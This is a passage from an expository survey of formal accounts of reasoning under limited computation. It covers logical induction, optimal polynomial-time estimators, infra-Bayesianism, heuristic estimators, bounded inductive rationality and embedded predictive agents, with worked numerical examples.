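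Demski conceded that the blank can't be filled with the criterion itself. That would make any logical inductor a virtuous process, but two logical inductors need not trust each other, even if one has run for vastly longer. According to a theorem he had not published, they do come to trust each other on questions that are eventually answered. Undecidable sentences are never answered, and when two inductors' prices for such a sentence are converging to different values, the criterion gives neither inductor a reason to defer to the other.

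A logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices, but only as the output of a particular mathematical calculation. It need not trust what the computer running it will print tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the machine before then. People are in a worse position because they have no exact description of the process they would want to continue. Demski observes that they expect to reach better conclusions by doing more philosophy, but cannot say precisely what would count as doing it well and what would count as an interruption.

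## Other formal accounts of reasoners with limited computation

The logical induction criterion doesn't limit how bad a reasoner's prices can be before any given day, and an agent that relies on those prices may never correct a false belief about an action it avoids. Since 2016, several researchers have tried other definitions of what a reasoner with limited computation should achieve, and most of them gave up on pricing every sentence of arithmetic.

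### Estimates that no fast program can beat

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with a bet on a passing car. A friend claims that its number, 7614829, is not prime, and offers odds of ten to one. Few people could factor the number in their heads, but anyone can check that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. The prime number theorem gives a number of this size a chance of about 6% of being prime, and ruling out those three factors multiplies the chance by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4. The result is a little over one in five, so the bet is a good one. (It loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

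The theory concerns large supplies of such questions. For each size k, a probability distribution determines which yes-or-no questions are likely to come up. An estimator is a program that reads a question and outputs a number in time polynomial in k. Its error on a question is (p − t)², where p is its output and t is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

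average error of P ≤ average error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power.

Kosoy calls this a Bayesian notion because conditional expectations have a similar property. Suppose someone learns only whether the roll of a die was even. They minimize their average squared error by guessing 4 after an even roll and 3 after an odd one, which are the conditional expectations. Kosoy also uses the least average squared error, but among rules that a fast program can follow rather than rules that use only the information learned. The theory has no prior over hypotheses, and its estimators need not condition on theorems.

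The estimates still behave much like probabilities. Under some technical conditions they are calibrated, and the estimates for two incompatible claims add up to the estimate that one or the other is true. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate of A among the questions where B is true, as long as B is not too rare. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then for some questions no fast program can do better than always answering one half, even though a calculation would settle each one.

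Conditional estimates can also be meaningful when the condition is false. If it is hard enough to find out that B is false, any two optimal estimators nearly agree, on average, about the probability of A given B, even on questions where B is false. An updateless agent needs something like this when it reasons as if a digit of pi had the wrong parity. But the result applies only while the parity is too hard to compute, and Garrabrant's difficulty arises after the agent has computed it.

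Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist for a large class of problems in which practice questions are easy to generate along with their answers. For example, a teacher can multiply two large primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in a 3. She knows the answer, but a student who sees only the product may have no quick way to find it. The estimator generates many such questions, runs every sufficiently short program on them with a time limit, and answers the real question with the program that had the smallest total error. For problems outside this class, an optimal estimator may need "advice", a short string of hints that depends on k and may be uncomputable.

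The theory covers only questions whose answers can be used to score estimates, so it doesn't apply to a sentence like "PA is consistent" taken alone. It also doesn't solve the problem of single questions. An estimator could assign any probability to the question about 7614829 and still be optimal, because one question hardly affects the average score.

### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy's later work weakens the grain-of-truth assumption, which is that one of the reasoner's hypotheses is exactly right. It uses incomplete models, which are sets of probability distributions that share some feature. For example, Eve's opinion that every even-numbered bit is 1 corresponds to the set of all distributions with that property, whatever they imply about the odd bits. In 2017 Kosoy described a forecasting method that works with any list of incomplete models. If the process that generates the observations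 belongs to one of these sets, the forecasts approach that set. The reasoner therefore needs a true description of only part of the world. Kosoy has said that logical induction was one influence on this move away from purely Bayesian methods.

From 2020, Kosoy and Appel developed the idea into a theory of decisions called infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions in place of a single prior, and rates each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. The hard part is learning from evidence, as a standard puzzle about an urn shows. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent must choose one of two bets on the next ball:

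| | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $1 | 0 | $1 | 1/3 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | $1 | $1 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers bet 2. Suppose it then learns that the ball is not yellow and may change its bet. If it conditions each distribution in its set, the chance of red is at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be zero, since there may be no black balls. It would switch to bet 1, although it preferred bet 2 before and both bets pay the same on a yellow ball.

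Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents the switch. For each distribution, the agent removes the yellow cases without scaling up the remaining probabilities, and it records what its bet would have earned in the cases it removed. If b and y are the original chances of black and yellow, bet 1 is now worth 1/3 + y and bet 2 is worth b + y, which is always 2/3. The lowest values are the same as before, so the agent keeps bet 2. Kosoy and Appel proved that this kind of update always agrees with the plan the agent would have made at the start. When the set contains just one distribution, the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian. When it contains more than one, the agent's response to evidence also depends on what it would have earned from events that did not happen, which conditioning ignores.

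The theory can also handle problems with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains either $1 million or nothing, so in a naive worst-case analysis, taking it alone is worth nothing and taking both boxes is worth $1,000. Kosoy and Appel add a rule that any outcome in which the prediction is wrong counts as infinitely good, which rules it out as the worst case. If the agent takes only the closed box and finds it empty, the prediction was wrong, so the worst case for taking one box is now $1 million. The worst case for taking both is still $1,000.

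Infra-Bayesianism makes progress on how to use hypotheses that are only partly true and how to make choices that match an earlier plan, two problems that logical induction left open. But in its basic form it doesn't determine how confident an agent should be in an unproved conjecture, and finding the worst case over a large set of distributions may take far more computation than the agent has. In 2021 Kosoy extended the framework to hypotheses about what programs output, which brings it closer to logical uncertainty.

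### Estimates that respond to arguments

Neither theory says how confident to be that there are infinitely many twin primes. Number theorists do have a way to estimate how many there are. They start by treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, and then correct for each connection they notice:

| Facts taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| How common primes are | 6,200 |
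| x and x + 2 are both odd or both even | 12,500 |
| How their remainders on division by 3 are related | 9,400 |
| The same for every larger prime | 8,250 |

The second row is double the first because x is odd half the time, and x and x + 2 are then each twice as likely to be prime, which gives a factor of 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. The third row is lower because 3 divides neither x nor x + 2 for only 1/3 of all x, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The actual count is 8,169. These calculations prove nothing about twin primes, since some unnoticed connection might make the estimate wrong.

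In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, asked whether a program could reason like this about any mathematical quantity. They defined a heuristic estimator as an algorithm that takes a quantity and a list of arguments and outputs an estimate. By default it presumes independence, so it estimates the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y, until an argument shows that X and Y are related. Among other properties, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and it should respect proofs. None of the candidates they examined had all of these properties. They left open whether any estimator could accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

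An estimator of this sort wouldn't condition on anything. An argument changes its estimate by adding structure that the previous calculation left out, so the estimator needs no prior probability of encountering that argument. It would still face a problem like Demski's troll, because a person who supplied only the argument about odd and even numbers would leave the estimate for twin primes about 50% too high.

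In 2024, Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given the argument π, then the estimate of the error, G(Y − G(Y | π) | π), should be zero. This resembles the rule that a Bayesian's present belief equals her expected future belief. They also tried to require that the errors average to zero over a family of quantities, but met obstacles even in the two narrow problems they studied.

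In 2025 Neyman put forward a conjecture about whether suitable arguments exist. It concerns reversible circuits, such as one that turns 30 bits into 30 other bits. About a million inputs to that circuit end in ten zeros, and if the circuit behaved randomly, roughly a thousand of those would give outputs that also end in ten zeros. If none did, that would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something in the circuit's structure accounted for it. The conjecture, stated for circuits of every size, is that some fast program for checking explanations would accept a short explanation for every circuit with this property, but would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

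By January 2026 the group was testing its ideas on very small neural networks. It was trying to estimate a network's accuracy from its internal structure, using less computation than running the network on many samples would take. The group has not produced a general heuristic estimator. Of the theories in this section, the group's theory addresses the problem of single questions most directly, but it has the fewest theorems.

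### Hypotheses that bid for control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses decisions rather than probabilities. In each of a series of choices, an agent picks an option, estimates its reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward. The agent also considers a list of hypotheses, for example all those a program can compute within some time limit. For each choice, a hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

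The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- It rejects a hypothesis only for a reason. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The rewards from these tests, minus what the hypothesis promised, must add up to an ever larger loss.

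These conditions remove the false belief that made Garrabrant's agent take $5 every day. As before, $5 is worth 0.5 and $10 is worth 1. If the agent kept taking $5 with an estimate of 0.5, the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" would promise more every day, so the agent would have to test it. Each test yields the promised reward of 1, so the hypothesis's losses never grow and the agent has no reason to keep rejecting it. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 from some day on. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, which means that it takes the $10 on all but a vanishing fraction of days.

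Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction to construct such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity. In the following example, a hypothesis called Five recommends the $5, promises 0.5 and starts out very rich. Ten recommends the $10, promises 1 and starts with nothing. Its allowance is 1/4 in round 1, 1/8 in round 2, 1/12 in round 3 and so on.

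| Round | Five's bid | Ten's bid | Agent takes | Ten's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | $5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | $5 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | $5 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | $10 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 | $10 | 1.09 |

In round 5 Ten pays 0.52 and collects 1, and from then on it can always afford to bid its full promise. Five's wealth makes no difference, because it never bids more than it promises. For the same reason, a rich hypothesis that promises only 0.01 from the $10 can bid only 0.01 for it, so it can't keep the agent away from the $10 the way the rich trader did in Garrabrant's market.

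The agent is too optimistic. A hypothesis that keeps predicting a reward of 1 for a harmful option will eventually accumulate enough allowance to win again, so the agent will take that option infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The guarantee about long-run averages gives no protection if a single trial is fatal. The agent also considers only the reward of the present choice, not its effect on later ones.

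The main theorem generalises the argument about the $10. If one option always gives a reward of at least some amount when the agent takes it, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, then the agent's average reward is eventually at least that high. A similar theorem covers options that only look random. For example, an agent repeatedly choosing between a sure 0.6 and the value of a distant binary digit of pi learns to take the 0.6, provided that no program within its computing power can predict the digits.

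The main theorem also implies that the agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, as long as the predictor foresees the agent's tests as well as its habits. If the predictor foresaw only habits, the agent could test the closed box and find it empty, which would make the promise of a million look false.

Garrabrant's second obstacle, the hidden bit, remains. Suppose the agent had settled on the best policy, which earns 5 thousandths when the bit is 0 and 110 thousandths when it is 1, an average of 57.5. A hypothesis that recommends $10 and promises 10 thousandths when the bit is 0 would always keep its promise, and so would one that promises 110 thousandths when the bit is 1. The agent's estimates would therefore have to average at least 60 thousandths. This would overestimate what it earns, so it cannot stay with the best policy.

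An agent of this kind can run with fairly little computation. It needs only slightly more time than the slowest hypotheses it considers, whereas the algorithm for logical induction has to search for balanced prices. The agent cannot run within the same time limit as its hypotheses, because one of them could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

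Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately avoid the usual standard in learning theory, low regret. Regret is what another option would have earned minus what the agent earned. In one of their examples, an agent can take a sure 0.5 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The agent should take the 0.5, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, but the agent will then always have a regret of 0.5. In a version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second earns 0.25 with no regret.

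They also prove that two such agents, playing a game against each other, can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents can settle on mutual cooperation, even though neither plans beyond the current round. Many worse patterns are also possible, so the theory does not predict that the agents will cooperate.

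The theory is the least Bayesian of those described here, because its agent has no prior and need not assign a probability to any sentence. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could give the agent coherent beliefs. They conjecture that one could build an agent that meets the existing criterion from a logical inductor that randomises its actions.

### Whether agents need beliefs about logic

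A theory of rational agents may not need probabilities for logical sentences if an agent can choose well without them. Kosoy and Demski argued about this in 2019. Kosoy prefers to begin with what an agent should achieve and leave its inner workings open. Her usual standard is a bound on regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than one that knew its environment from the start. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she claims that for any reasonable algorithm that learns from rewards, this regret, averaged over some natural prior, must go to zero in the limit. The standard does not refer to logic, and she saw no result connecting beliefs about logic with higher rewards.

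Demski replied that the same objection would apply to prediction. An agent ultimately wants reward, and it could learn from rewards alone by keeping whichever strategies had earned them. Yet practice at predicting what it will see somehow makes an agent better at acting, even in situations where it has never acted before. He thinks practice at reasoning helps in the same way. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve a great deal by working through imaginary games, and is then limited more by time to think than by the number of real games played. He expects any sufficiently advanced agent to do something similar, though he had no theorem to show it.

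Kosoy answered with a half-finished proposal that she named Turing reinforcement learning. The agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose its experience fits a hypothesis involving a short but very slow program. The agent can learn the hypothesis from few observations because it is simple, but the program's answers arrive too late to use. A much longer program might give the same answers quickly. Learning that program from experience would take a huge number of observations, but the agent can use its spare time to run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. It can then apply the hypothesis quickly without having proved any theorems. Kosoy would likewise take agents that can read each other's code, pair them up in many games, and let them learn from experience how to interpret programs.

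This proposal incorporates much of Demski's point, since the agent profits from computations it carries out before it needs them. Kosoy and Demski still disagree about sentences that no finite computation settles, such as claims about all numbers. Demski did not want to separate these from other mathematical questions, because any restriction might exclude something useful. Unlike Kosoy, he also aims to understand how people manage to judge conjectures, whether or not this earns them anything. Kosoy's position on rewards is stronger so far. Demski has since written that he doesn't think he could name a decision problem on which an agent would do badly because it failed to respect logic.

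### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, return to a fully Bayesian agent, but give it hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own choices as separate. Theirs predicts its own actions along with its observations and conditions on both.

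The agent's actions can then be evidence about other agents. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The agent assigns 60% probability to universes in which the opponent runs the same program and will make the same move. In the rest, the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The expected value of cooperating is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 2.4, and that of defecting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 1.6, so the agent cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior in the style of Solomonoff always makes some connection of this kind between an agent and its environment, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

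The main convergence result of Meulemans and colleagues assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses. Under this assumption, the agents' predictions become accurate, and each agent ends up playing nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the assumption with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random, much as a logical inductor's price for a sentence about that price settles near 50 cents.

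This theory is more about agents that are part of their world than about agents with limited computation, because it relies on an oracle that no program can fully replace. The oracle removes the contradictions of self-prediction while keeping Bayes' rule.

A more recent proposal, by a researcher whom Richard Ngo mentored, tries to derive the notion of an action from logical induction. If some mechanism makes certain statements true whenever a logical inductor expects them to be, the inductor should learn this pattern. The proposal calls such statements actions, and it defines goals as statements that the inductor considers likely and that depend on its actions. These definitions are still informal, and their author admits that they count some things as actions that clearly are not.

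The proposal also treats the order in which the algorithm lists its traders as a source of preferences. On this reading, the agent that takes $5 forever prefers $5, and a different order of traders would give it a different preference. This seems a poor description. As Eisenstat pointed out, the agent would change its choice if the market had to respect a proof that the other option pays $10, and a proof about payoffs would not sway someone who really preferred the smaller sum.
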